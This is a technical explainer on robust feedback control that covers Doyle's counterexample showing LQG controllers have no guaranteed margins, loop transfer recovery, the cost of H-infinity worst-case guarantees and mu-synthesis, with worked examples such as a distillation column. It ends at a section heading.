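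Engineers still use the guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR design with a backstepping design. Their margins are equally large on the plant studied, but the inequality guarantees the LQR design's margins at every flight condition, without a separate check. The guarantee covers only the plant's inputs, however. Once the designers add a disturbance estimator, the gain of the yaw-rate sensor can rise by at most a factor of 40.

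The regulator can keep |S| from ever exceeding 1 without contradicting Bode's integral because its loop gain falls only as 1/s, the exception described earlier. For a = 1 and q = 99, the integral is −14.1. One additional lag in an actuator or sensor raises the integral to π, so |S| must then exceed 1 at some frequencies.

The delay the regulator can tolerate has no guaranteed minimum either. As q rises from nearly zero to 9,999 in the one-state example, the phase margin improves from 60 to 89 degrees, but the smallest delay that destabilises the loop shrinks from 0.60 to 0.015 seconds. A higher gain raises the frequency at which |L| = 1, and the same delay produces more phase lag at a higher frequency.

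Digital controllers lose the guarantee altogether, because they act only once per time step. If an error doubles at each step, a gain of 2 removes it in one step, but a gain of 3 makes it change sign each time without shrinking. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example in which the largest gain increase that keeps the system stable shrinks to zero as the penalty on control effort falls, even though the regulator measures both states.

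In the 1970s, supporters of LQG cited the regulator's guarantees as evidence that optimal controllers were inherently robust. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) later described those guarantees as having no practical value and called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

### From the Trident submarine to Doyle's note

Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace the crisis to 1975 at an MIT laboratory headed by Michael Athans, a leading proponent of LQG. A classified study, with Athans as a consultant, had produced an LQG controller for a Trident submarine. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly. Another study tried LQG on the F-8C Crusader, a jet aircraft, and recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory.

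In 1971 Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had warned that a good design should keep an adequate margin when the gains of several loops change in any combination, and that LQG theory did not require this. Earlier generations of engineers had routinely used stability margins. But by 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods, and textbooks treated the phase margin as little more than an aid for estimating how a loop would respond.

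Athans wanted to find out what was wrong, and the first results were encouraging. In June 1975, his student P. K. Wong proved in his master's thesis that an LQR controller with several inputs can tolerate having the gains on all of them halved, or increased by any amount, at the same time. Safonov and Athans added the 60-degree phase margin in 1976 and published the result in a journal the following year. Their title referred to LQG regulators, but the proof required measuring every state. Nobody yet knew whether any margin remained when a Kalman filter estimated the states.

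Harvey and colleagues at Honeywell had been working since 1974 on turning optimal control into a practical design method. They noticed that a loop gain falling only as 1/s often failed specifications that called for strong attenuation at high frequencies. The usual remedy is to add a compensator, a filter that makes the gain drop faster but reduces the margin somewhat. A Kalman filter plays the same role in the loop, so they examined the margins with one in place and found that none could be guaranteed. Doyle published the proof in August 1978 in a two-page note. Its entire abstract is "There are none," as quoted in MacMillan and McCuller (2026), *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*.

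### Doyle's counterexample

The plant in the note has two states, one command u and one sensor y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The transfer function from u to y is 1/(s − 1)², so the plant has two unstable poles at 1 but no delay and no zero in the right half-plane. The controller must minimise the long-run average of

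q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The best regulator is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The best filter multiplies the difference between the measured and the predicted y by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and adds the product to the estimated rates of change of both states. The LQG controller uses the filter's estimates of x₁ and x₂ in the formula for u.

Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the force in the model, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The plant and the filter together have four states, and the poles of the closed loop are the roots of

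s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

The loop is stable only if all the roots have negative real parts, which is impossible unless every coefficient is positive. The gain error m appears only in the last two, and these give the conditions

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0,
1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

With q = σ = 60, the square roots are both 8, so f = d = 10 and df = 100. The first condition becomes m > 0.92 and the second m < 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than its model therefore makes the loop with the optimal controller unstable. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a complete stability test raises the lower limit to 0.93. If the regulator could measure both states directly, the loop would be stable for any m above 2/f = 0.2.

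| q and σ | f and d | Stable range of m, both states measured | Stable range of m, with the filter | Size of S for constant disturbances, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 | 19 |
| 60 | 10 | above 0.20 | 0.930 to 1.010 | 101 |
| 9,996 | 102 | above 0.02 | 0.9905 to 1.0001 | 10,405 |

As q and σ grow, the range shrinks toward m = 1 from both sides, so no margin, however small, holds for every choice of weights. Doyle noted the irony that giving control effort little weight (large q) and assuming strong disturbances (large σ) were both popular ways to improve a design's sensitivity.

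The last column of the table shows where the loop is weakest. At zero frequency L equals −df/(1 + df), which is −0.990 when df is 100, so the loop passes within 0.01 of the critical point and amplifies a constant disturbance in the output 101 times. The cost function barely penalises this, because when the plant is at rest and w is zero, the first equation makes x₁ + x₂ zero whatever the value of x₁, so the weight q never penalises a steady offset. The filter's design also takes no precaution against slow errors, because w enters both equations equally and a constant w therefore has no lasting effect on y.

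Bode's integral requires some amplification here, because the two unstable poles make the integral equal to 2π. The optimisation puts the most amplification at zero frequency, where neither the cost nor the noise model gives it any weight.

### Is every LQG design fragile?

The counterexample shows that optimality alone does not guarantee a margin on every plant, though this does not mean every LQG design is fragile. Doyle concluded that LQG designers must test the margins of each design, as classical engineers do.

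He also remarked that counterexamples with a stable plant and no zeros in the right half-plane were easy to construct, but he did not give one. Lee and colleagues have since supplied one for digital control, in a paper mainly about learning LQG controllers from data. Both modes of their plant halve at each step, and its only zero is also stable. Yet the sensitivity of the optimal controller's cost to an error in actuator gain grows without limit as the sensor noise and the penalty on control shrink together. They concede that the unstable version of their example is contrived, but point to similar behaviour in real plants that respond much more strongly in some directions than in others.

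LIGO, which detects gravitational waves with lasers, uses more than 300 controllers to hold each detector at its operating point, and the noise they add hides faint signals. MacMillan and McCuller computed LQG controllers for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned, using various weights for mirror movement and lost detection range. All of them had phase margins below 10 degrees, compared with a usual minimum of 30, and the closed-loop gain could peak at about 70 times its value for constant signals. LIGO's operating conditions drift, so controllers like these would not be safe to use. Limiting the peak with a technique from H-infinity control restored a phase margin of about 45 degrees but increased the noise.

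Sometimes the plant itself causes the poor margins. The MIT lecture designs an LQG controller for a pendulum balanced on a cart, using only a measurement of the cart's position. The loop is stable if the model is exact, but a tiny change of gain in either direction makes it unstable, almost regardless of the weights. This plant has an unstable pole at about 5.6 and a right half-plane zero at about 5. By the bound given earlier for a pole and a zero, the peak of |S| is at least about 17 for every linear controller that stabilises it. A different design method could not make this loop robust, but adding a sensor for the pendulum's angle would remove the zero.

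In other cases, the fault lies in how the designer formulated the problem. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook shows LQG performing poorly on the slow plant that first moves in the wrong direction. *You are not fair with LQG!* records a complaint about this from Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University. He penalised the accumulated error directly, made the filter slightly faster than the regulator, and got a response similar to that of the book's preferred design. His point was accepted in the reply.

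### Buying the margins back

Doyle's note ended with a possible remedy, which Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, worked out in full. The designer computes the filter for a plant with more noise than the real one has, and the fictitious noise enters where the actuator acts. Harvey and colleagues give the formula. If Q₀ is the true intensity of the disturbances and B describes how commands enter the plant, the designer replaces Q₀ with

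Q₀ + ρ²BVBᵀ,

where V is a positive definite matrix of the designer's choice and ρ sets the amount of fictitious noise. As ρ grows, the filter relies less on the model's prediction of what each command will do and more on the measurements. An error in the actuator's gain then does less damage. In the limit the loop gain becomes that of the regulator with every state measured, which is why engineers call the method loop transfer recovery. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), it matured quickly, even for plants with several inputs and outputs.

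Skogestad recently tried this on the original counterexample and wrote to Doyle about the results. He first found that no choice of q and σ gives the original design acceptable margins. Both f and d are always greater than 4, so the two stability conditions never allow m to go below 0.875 or above 1.0625. That range is too narrow in practice, even without extreme weights.

He thinks the unusual feature is the disturbance, which enters both states at once. When he designed the filter, he let the disturbance enter only the second state, where the command also enters, and then increased its intensity. He also tried a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which combines the error, its integral and its rate of change. He tuned it with a simple rule that treated the plant as 1/s².

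| Controller, with q = 1 | Stable range of m | Phase margin | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | above 0.47 | 62° | 0.27 s |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° | 0.27 s |
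| PID | above 0.33 | 46° | 0.08 s |

Moving the disturbance makes almost no difference while σ is 1. The margins return only when the assumed noise is very large, and then they nearly match the regulator's. The PID controller does well without any optimisation, so a robust loop is possible for this plant. But the PID controller is much faster than the others and tolerates less delay than even the fragile LQG design.

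Recovery increases the estimation error the filter was meant to minimise. If the real disturbance is still Doyle's, with σ = 1, the optimal filter estimates x₁ with an error variance of 4.2. The filter designed for σ = 10⁶ raises this to 36, and the one designed for σ = 10¹² raises it to about 1,060, because a filter that follows the measurements so closely also follows their noise. Harvey and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the estimate. The designer can stop at any point along this trade-off, and the first steps may be worth far more than the last. Going from σ = 10⁶ to 10¹², for example, adds 10 degrees of phase margin but multiplies the error variance by about 30.

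If the plant has a zero in the right half-plane, no filter can fully recover the regulator's loop. |S| never exceeds 1 in that loop, but for such a plant the weighted form of Bode's integral requires |S| to exceed 1 at some frequency whenever it falls below 1 at others. Ursu and Toader report that designs with loop transfer recovery can lose their robustness too.

Skogestad wrote his letter because he was puzzled that engineers seldom mention Doyle's problem even though, in his view, LQG is used almost everywhere today in the form of model predictive control. This method computes the best sequence of future commands, applies the first one and then repeats the calculation. He asked Doyle whether bad cases are rare when engineers choose reasonable weights. He also observed that most stability proofs for model predictive control assume perfect measurements of every state, so they don't apply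 when the controller relies on an estimator.

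## How much average performance does a worst-case guarantee cost?

LQG control minimises an average cost, while H-infinity control minimises a worst case. A low worst case guarantees stability under small model errors. George Zames introduced H-infinity control in 1981, partly to emphasise uncertainty about the plant, according to Doyle. An engineer can calculate both the average and the worst case for the same closed loop, and so work out how much average performance must be given up for a better worst case.

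### Area and peak

Let G be the closed loop's transfer function from a disturbance w to everything the designer wants to keep small, usually the errors and the control effort. The H2 norm comes from the area under its squared size, over positive and negative frequencies:

‖G‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω.

If w is white noise, which is equally strong at every frequency, this is the average of the squared output, the quantity that LQG control minimises. The H-infinity norm is the height of the peak:

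‖G‖∞ = max |G(jω)|.

It is the largest amplification that the loop gives to any sine wave, and no other disturbance of finite energy gets a larger one.

Take a plant with one measured state, dx/dt = ax + u + w, and the controller u = −kx, where k is larger than a. If the designer wants to keep both x and u small, |G|² is (1 + k²)/(ω² + (k − a)²). The area and the peak are then

average cost = (1 + k²)/(2(k − a)),
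worst-case gain = √(1 + k²)/(k − a).

The gain peaks at zero frequency, so the worst disturbance is a constant push. The average cost is lowest at k = a + √(a² + 1), the LQR gain from the previous section with q = 1. For an unstable plant with a = 1, k and the average cost are both 2.41, and the worst-case gain is 1.85.

### Why the peak limits model error

The small-gain theorem, which Zames published in 1966, connects the peak to model error. Suppose a model error Δ feeds the loop's outputs back in as a disturbance. Each pass around the loop multiplies the signal by at most ‖G‖∞‖Δ‖∞. If that product is below 1, the signal shrinks geometrically with each pass and the loop stays stable. The earlier test, which compared relative errors with 1/|T|, is a special case.

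Like that test, the condition is both necessary and sufficient if the uncertainty set contains every error up to a given size. Doyle credits robust control with showing that it is necessary, since the small-gain methods of the 1960s showed only that it is sufficient.

In the example, suppose the true growth rate is a + δ₁ and the actuator delivers 1 + δ₂ times the force in the model. These errors act like a disturbance δ₁x + δ₂u, and their combined size is √(δ₁² + δ₂²). With k = 2.41, the theorem guarantees stability for any size below 1/1.85 = 0.54. The guarantee is tight, because a growth rate of 1.21 with an actuator at half strength produces errors of exactly this size, and the true loop then stops settling.

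Doyle writes that this link to stability, rather than concern about worst-case disturbances, was the main reason for developing H-infinity methods: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." He admits that without that link, treating noise as an adversary that always excites the peak frequency would seem misguided.

### A game with a dial

To design a controller whose worst-case gain is at most γ, we can imagine a game. The engineer chooses u and an opponent chooses w. The engineer tries to make

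J = ∫(x² + u² − γ²w²) dt

as small as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as large as possible but pays γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. If the engineer can keep J at or below zero from a standing start, the energy of the outputs never exceeds γ² times the energy of the disturbance, so the worst-case gain is at most γ.

Since x starts and ends at zero, adding the rate of change of Xx² inside the integral does not alter J, whatever the constant X. If X is a positive solution of

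1 + 2aX − (1 − 1/γ²)X² = 0,

then J becomes

J = ∫[(u + Xx)² − γ²(w − Xx/γ²)²] dt.

The engineer removes the first square by choosing u = −Xx, and what remains cannot be positive. The opponent's best reply is w = Xx/γ², which pushes x further in the direction it has already moved, as if the plant were more unstable than the model. Solving the quadratic gives

k = X = (a + √(a² + 1 − 1/γ²))/(1 − 1/γ²).

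When γ is infinite, the penalty on disturbances is too high for the opponent to use any, and k is the LQR gain. Lowering γ reduces the penalty and raises k. The results for a = 1 follow.

| Design level γ | k | Average cost | Increase over the optimum | Worst-case gain | Model error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (LQR) | 2.41 | 2.41 | none | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 2.53 | 5% | 1.55 | 0.64 |
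| 1.5 | 4.04 | 2.85 | 18% | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 7.01 | 4.17 | 73% | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 | 6.59 | 173% | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 1.05 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 378% | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The first step lowers the worst-case gain by 16% and raises the average cost by only 5%, because the average cost is flat near its minimum. The last step lowers the gain by only 4% and adds another 75% to the average cost. When the gain is close to 1, halving its distance from 1 roughly doubles the average cost.

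No linear controller can bring the gain below 1 on this plant. In terms of s, the plant's equation is (s − a)x = u + w, so u = −w at s = a. The transfer function from w to u therefore has size 1 at a point in the right half-plane, and its peak must be at least that large by the argument used earlier for unstable poles and zeros. Above this limit there is a trade-off, since average performance worsens as the gain approaches 1.

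A stable plant has no such point. For a = −1, the average cost is lowest at k = 0.41, where it is 0.414 and the worst-case gain is 0.765. Raising k to 1 brings the worst-case gain down to its minimum of 0.707 and increases the average cost by only 21%, to 0.5. Raising k further makes both worse. At k = 2, the average cost is 0.83 and the worst-case gain is 0.745. The increase in average cost is larger for more unstable plants. Designing for γ = 1.2 puts the average cost 73% above the optimum when a = 1 and 90% above it when a = 3.

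For larger plants, the quadratic becomes a matrix equation called a Riccati equation, and noisy sensors require a second one for the estimator. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989), in *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, proved that a controller with a worst-case gain below γ exists exactly when both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of these solutions is smaller than γ². The last condition links the regulator and the filter, which an LQG designer computes separately. An engineer can find the best achievable worst case by lowering γ until a condition fails. The first general solution, from 1984, needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers.

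### What makes the price high?

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a general formula for this loss of average performance in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. They borrowed adversarial training from machine learning, where a model learns from examples that an adversary has altered to cause errors. In their version, random noise and an adversary with limited power both disturb the plant. When the controller measures every state, the best controller is an H-infinity controller from the game above, at a level γ that depends on the adversary's power limit and on the noise.

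They then removed the adversary and compared this controller's average cost with that of LQR. Far from the limit, the extra cost is at most of the order of

σ²/(γ⁴ν),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ν measures controllability, the ease with which commands can move the state. More exactly, ν describes the direction in which commands move the state least. If the actuator hardly reaches some part of the plant, ν is small and the bound is large. The fourth power of γ matches the cheap first steps in the example: doubling γ from 5 to 10 there cuts the extra average cost about sixteenfold.

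The result assumes that the plant is linear, does not change with time and moves in discrete steps. It also assumes that the controller measures every state and that commands can reach every state. The noise must be equally strong in all directions and independent from one step to the next, and the adversary must be able to push on each state directly. γ must exceed its lowest possible value by a margin that grows as ν shrinks, so the bound does not cover the steepest part of the curve.

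A companion lower bound on the loss in average performance also falls as 1/γ⁴, and it grows when disturbances can easily move the state of the LQR loop. So this family of controllers does lose some average performance, though another controller with the same guarantee might lose less.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, derived similar bounds on the loss in average performance when estimating a state from noisy measurements. This loss depends on observability, which is how clearly the measurements reveal the state. For a filter with one state, the lower bound closely followed the true loss, while the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The upper bounds are therefore better for identifying which properties matter than for predicting the loss.

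Controllers that act on noisy measurements have both problems at once, and Lee and colleagues relied on experiments to study them. They used a two-state plant in which one parameter sets how strongly the second state drives the first. The command acts only on the second state and the sensor measures only the first, so lowering this parameter worsens both controllability and observability. As they lowered it, the effects of poorer controllability and observability compounded, and the gap in average performance between the LQG and robust controllers widened.

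They also revisited Leong and Doyle's balancing problem, in which a camera watches a single point on a pole. Lowering the point makes the pole harder to observe, and this also widened the trade-off.

In a second test on the pole, Lee and colleagues designed linear controllers on a simplified model and ran them on the full nonlinear equations, with only slight random noise. This time the robust controller had a clearly lower average cost than LQG for all three camera positions, and its advantage grew as the camera looked lower. LQG was no longer optimal because the simplified model differed from the full equations. The table above therefore shows performance losses on the nominal model, and on the real plant a robust controller may even perform better on average than LQG.

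### Stopping at the guarantee you need

In the game for γ = 1.5, the controller achieved a worst-case gain of 1.37, lower than the required 1.5. Mixed H2/H-infinity design avoids this unneeded margin by minimising the average cost subject to a ceiling on the worst-case gain. In the example with a = 1, the constant gain that meets a ceiling of 1.5 with the lowest average cost is k = 3.30. Its average cost is 2.58, which is 7% above the optimum, compared with 18% for the game's controller. With a ceiling of 1.2, the increase is 61%, compared with 73% for the game's controller.

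Both methods choose points on the same frontier, at least among constant gains, because raising k above 2.41 increases the average cost and lowers the worst-case gain. The mixed design stops at the requested point, but on larger plants its controllers are often complicated to express and compute. Lee and colleagues propose their adversarial version partly because the average performance it gives up is easier to analyse. In the nonlinear pole test, it performed about as well as a mixed design.

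### Changing what the guarantee covers

In *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021) define regret as a controller's cost minus the cost of a clairvoyant controller that knows all future disturbances. Regret-optimal control minimises the largest regret, instead of the largest cost, over all disturbances of a given energy. An H-infinity controller may devote most of its effort to a disturbance that would cause a high cost even for the clairvoyant controller. Regret includes only the part of that cost that the clairvoyant controller would have avoided.

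Sabag and colleagues tested the idea on standard models of an aircraft, a helicopter and a chemical reactor. The table below restates their results as multiples of the best value for each model. The worst-case figures are squared gains.

| Model | Average cost, regret-optimal | Average cost, H-infinity | Worst case, H2 | Worst case, regret-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.17 | 88 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
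| Helicopter | 66 | 120 | 2.37 | 1.23 |
| Reactor | 12.9 | 16.8 | 3.35 | 1.22 |

On the aircraft, accepting a worst case 4% above the minimum cuts the average cost from 88 times the optimum to 1.17 times. The factor of 88 exaggerates how much average performance the guarantee requires giving up, because many controllers can have nearly the same peak, and minimizing the H-infinity norm does not favor the one with the smallest area. Sabag and colleagues describe their controller as generally close to the optimum on both measures. Their figures support this for the aircraft, but on the other two models its average cost is far above the optimum.

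Regret-optimal control has no parameter for trading average cost against worst-case gain, and its definition doesn't ensure that the resulting controller lies on the frontier between them. It guarantees a bound on regret relative to the clairvoyant controller instead. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) proves that a controller meets a given regret bound exactly when a reweighted version of the loop has an H-infinity norm below 1. The engineer therefore still solves an H-infinity problem, with weights that come from the clairvoyant's performance.

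Distributionally robust control does let the engineer adjust the degree of robustness, by choosing a distance r. The engineer estimates the probability distribution of the disturbances from data, then designs the controller to handle every distribution within r of the estimate. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square shift that turns one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) presents the problem as a game in which an adversary called the "Devil" picks the noise distribution after the engineer has picked the controller.

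Hajar, Kargin and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR*, show that the best controller approaches the H2 design as r shrinks to zero and the H-infinity design as r grows. On the same aircraft model with r = 1.5, its worst expected cost was 22.8% below that of the H2 controller and 19.2% below that of the H-infinity controller. It is designed to minimise that cost, so neither of the other two could have done better. At intermediate values of r, however, the controller need not have the lowest average cost possible for its worst-case gain.

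Exact solutions also need infinitely many internal states, so Hajar and colleagues approximate them. A second-order approximation stayed within 1% of the ideal cost, but a first-order one raised the cost at r = 1.5 from 153 to 5,789.

How much the controller changes depends on which distributions the set contains. Gramlich, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems*, note an earlier finding that a controller which measures every state changes only if the set allows disturbances to be correlated over time. The one-state example shows why. Doubling the strength of independent noise doubles the average cost for every k, so the best k remains 2.41 and the extra guarantee does not reduce average performance.

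Gramlich and colleagues also prove that distributionally robust control is a special case of an older problem, robust H2 control, and that standard software can solve this case. They take the plant's equations as known and let only the noise vary. The full robust H2 problem requires good average performance on the worst plant in an uncertainty set, which LQG did not guarantee. Paganini (1995), in *Robust ℋ2 Performance*, found tests for this property that are no harder to compute than the corresponding H-infinity tests, even when the model errors have a known structure. These tests check an existing controller, and Doyle noted a year later that some questions about designing one remained open.

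## How does mu-synthesis use what is known about model errors?

Engineers often know which parts of a model are likely to be wrong. For example, a valve may let through 20% more liquid than the controller commanded, but that error does not open a second valve elsewhere in the plant. The H-infinity guarantee does not use this knowledge, because it covers every error up to a given size. Mu-synthesis uses it to design controllers for errors with a specified structure. The method is named after the structured singular value, mu (μ), which Doyle introduced in 1982.

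### When the form of an error matters

NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (μ)* (2025), a workshop lecture, has an example with two actuators and two outputs:

dy₁/dt = u₁ + 10u₂
dy₂/dt = u₂

The controller sets u₁ = −y₁ and u₂ = −y₂. Suppose actuator errors δ₁ and δ₂ change the forces delivered to (1 + δ₁)u₁ and (1 + δ₂)u₂. Then y₂ decays at the rate 1 + δ₂, and once it is negligible, y₁ decays at the rate 1 + δ₁. The loop therefore stays stable for any two errors below 100%.

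Now suppose that the forces are right but a fraction ε of the first command leaks into the second actuator. The poles of the loop are then the roots of

s² + (2 + 10ε)s + 1.

At ε = −0.2 the middle term vanishes and the loop oscillates indefinitely. A 20% leak with its sign reversed does more harm than 99% errors in the two separate actuators. A test that allows errors of every form has to include the leak, so it guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.196. The lecture leaves the engineer to decide whether such a leak is physically possible. If it is not, the 0.196 limit is needlessly conservative.

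### What mu measures

The engineer separates what is known about the system from what is not. If an actuator's gain may be wrong by up to 20%, the engineer multiplies its nominal gain by 1 + 0.2δ, where δ is unknown but its magnitude is at most 1. After doing the same for every uncertain element, the engineer puts the unknowns into one matrix, Δ, and everything else, including the controller and weights such as 0.2, into another matrix, M. The two matrices form a feedback loop. Schuster (2023), in *Robust Stability and Performance Analysis for MIMO Systems*, describes the errors as "pulled out" of the system.

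Each source of error has its own block on the diagonal of Δ. All other entries are zero because a signal entering one faulty component does not come out of another. A block can be a single number, as for an actuator, or a full matrix if the engineer cannot rule out that signals in a group affect one another.

Mu is defined at each frequency by

1/μ(M) = the size of the smallest Δ with the stated structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0.

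The size of a matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector. If the determinant is zero, some combination of signals returns unchanged after passing through Δ and M, and so sustains itself. For a single loop, the corresponding condition is 1 + L = 0. If M is stable, the loop is stable for every Δ of size up to 1 exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

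If Δ is a single full block, μ equals the largest singular value of M, and the test becomes the H-infinity test. In NASA's example, the largest singular value peaks at 5.09, and its inverse is the 0.196 above. For two independent actuator errors, μ peaks at 1, which matches the limit of 100%.

Exact computation of μ becomes impractical for large problems, so engineers use an upper bound:

μ(M) ≤ the smallest size of DMD⁻¹,

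where D ranges over the matrices for which DΔ = ΔD. Such a D changes the units of the signals at each block without changing Δ. In the example, M has entries of size 1/|s + 1| on its diagonal and one other entry, of size 10|s|/|s + 1|², which reaches 5. If the second signal's units change by a factor of 100, that entry falls to at most 0.05 and the diagonal stays as it was, so the bound drops from 5.09 to just over 1. The same change of units would have made a leak look 100 times larger, which is why the trick is available only to an engineer who has ruled the leak out. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, note that the bound is exact for up to three full blocks.

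### Performance as one more block

Robust performance means that errors also stay small for every plant in the set. Let F be the closed-loop map from disturbances to errors for a particular Δ, weighted so that the errors are small enough when the size of F is below 1.

By the small-gain theorem, the size of F is below 1 exactly when F would remain stable in a loop with any block Δₚ of size up to 1. Nothing in the plant corresponds to Δₚ. The engineer adds it to the diagonal of Δ as a fictitious error that connects the outputs back to the disturbances. Skogestad and Postlethwaite prove that this works by splitting the determinant for the enlarged problem into two factors:

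det(I − M₁₁Δ) · det(I − FΔₚ),

where M₁₁ is the part of M that the real errors see. The first factor is never zero if the loop is stable for every Δ, and the second is never zero if F is always smaller than 1. A single test, μ below 1 for the enlarged Δ, therefore covers both stability and performance on every plant in the set.

For a single loop, the test reduces to a formula that follows from the algebra of S and T. Let 1/|W₁| be the largest sensitivity the engineer will accept at each frequency and |W₂| the largest relative model error. As before, a relative error δW₂ multiplies 1 + L by 1 + δW₂T, so in the worst case the sensitivity rises from |S| to |S|/(1 − |W₂T|). Keeping this below 1/|W₁| requires

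|W₁S| + |W₂T| < 1.

At low frequencies, where |T| is close to 1, a model error of 20% requires |S| on the nominal model to be 20% smaller than the sensitivity the engineer promises for the real plant. An error of 50% requires it to be half as large. As the error approaches 100%, the required |S| goes to zero, and the engineer can avoid this only by lowering |T|, which means giving up feedback at that frequency. Because S + T = 1, the sum of |S| and |T| is at least 1, so no controller can pass the test where |W₁| and |W₂| are both 1 or more. This means an engineer cannot promise to reduce disturbances at a frequency where the model may be wrong by 100%.

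A single loop that performs well on the model and remains stable for every error in the set has both terms below 1, so their sum is below 2 and the loop can miss the combined test by at most a factor of 2. Skogestad and colleagues say this partly explains why classical control, which dealt mostly with single loops, paid little attention to robust performance. With several inputs and outputs, the factor can be far larger.

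### The distillation column

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through the column, liquid runs down, and the lighter component collects at the top. Skogestad and colleagues modelled a column whose top product should contain 99% of the light component and whose bottom product should contain 1%. The controller adjusts two flows: the reflux, which is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup, which is vapour sent up from the heater at the bottom. With time in minutes, the changes in the two compositions are

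top = (0.878 × reflux − 0.864 × boilup)/(75s + 1)
bottom = (1.082 × reflux − 1.096 × boilup)/(75s + 1).

If reflux rises by 1 and boilup falls by 1, the top eventually changes by 1.74 and the bottom by 2.18. If both flows rise by 1, the top rises by only 0.014 and the bottom falls by 0.014. The first change alters how much product leaves at each end. Those amounts have to match the amount of each component in the feed, so even a small imbalance spoils both products. The second change only circulates more material inside the column, which makes both products slightly purer. The plant's condition number, the ratio of its largest gain to its smallest over all input directions, is 141.7.

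An obvious controller multiplies the errors by the inverse of the plant and by 0.7/s. In the model, each product then has a separate loop with L = 0.7/s and a time constant of 1.43 minutes, so changing one product's target does not affect the other product.

To raise the top composition by 1 and leave the bottom unchanged, the steady flows must rise by 39.9 for reflux and 39.4 for boilup. The compositions depend mostly on the difference between these two changes, which is only 0.5. If reflux changes by 20% more than commanded and boilup by 20% less, which Skogestad and colleagues consider a reasonable error for such plants, the flows rise by 47.9 and 31.5, and the difference grows to 16.4. The compositions then move toward changes of 14.8 and 17.3 instead of 1 and 0.

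Written as a matrix, the flow errors turn the loop gain from 0.7/s times the identity into 0.7/s times I + E, where E is the plant times the input errors times the plant's inverse:

| Unwanted change in | For each unit of correction to the top | For each unit of correction to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Top composition | 13.8 | −11.1 |
| Bottom composition | 17.3 | −13.8 |

Errors of 20% in the flows have become errors of more than 1,000% in the compositions. Feedback corrects them in the end. If the target for the top rises by 1 at time zero, the loop with these errors gives

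top = 1 + 34.1e^(−0.56t) − 35.1e^(−0.84t)
bottom = 43.2(e^(−0.56t) − e^(−0.84t)).

After about a minute and a half the compositions peak at 5.8 and 6.4, then settle at 1 and 0. The simulation by Skogestad and colleagues also shows both reaching about 6. The decay rates, 0.56 and 0.84, are the intended 0.7 reduced and increased by 20%, so the loop is never close to instability. The high peaks come from the large coefficients in front of the exponentials, which a stability margin does not measure.

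For the mu test, Skogestad and colleagues allowed an error in each flow of 20% for slow changes, rising to 100% at about 1 radian per minute to cover some neglected delay. They required no lasting control error, a response with a time constant of about 20 minutes, and disturbances at most doubled at any frequency. The inverse controller easily passes the separate tests, with 0.50 for performance on the model and 0.53 for stability with the errors. Its robust-performance value is 5.78 on the column, whereas in a single loop it could not exceed 1.03.

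Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a formula that accounts for the gap. For a controller that inverts a plant with condition number γ, and for input errors of any form,

μ² = a² + b² + ab(γ + 1/γ),

where a is |W₁S| and b is |W₂T|. If γ is 1, μ is a + b, as in a single loop. At 1 radian per minute a is 0.41 and b is 0.52, which add up to 0.93, but with γ = 141.7 the formula gives 5.56. On this column, ruling out leaks between the flows does not help, because two independent errors of opposite sign are already as harmful as any leak.

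A μ of 5.78 means that the column would just pass if both the errors and the performance demand were 5.78 times less severe. Worst-case performance is measured with the errors at full size, and Skogestad and Postlethwaite calculate that the weighted sensitivity can then reach about 45 times its limit.

### Giving up the inverse

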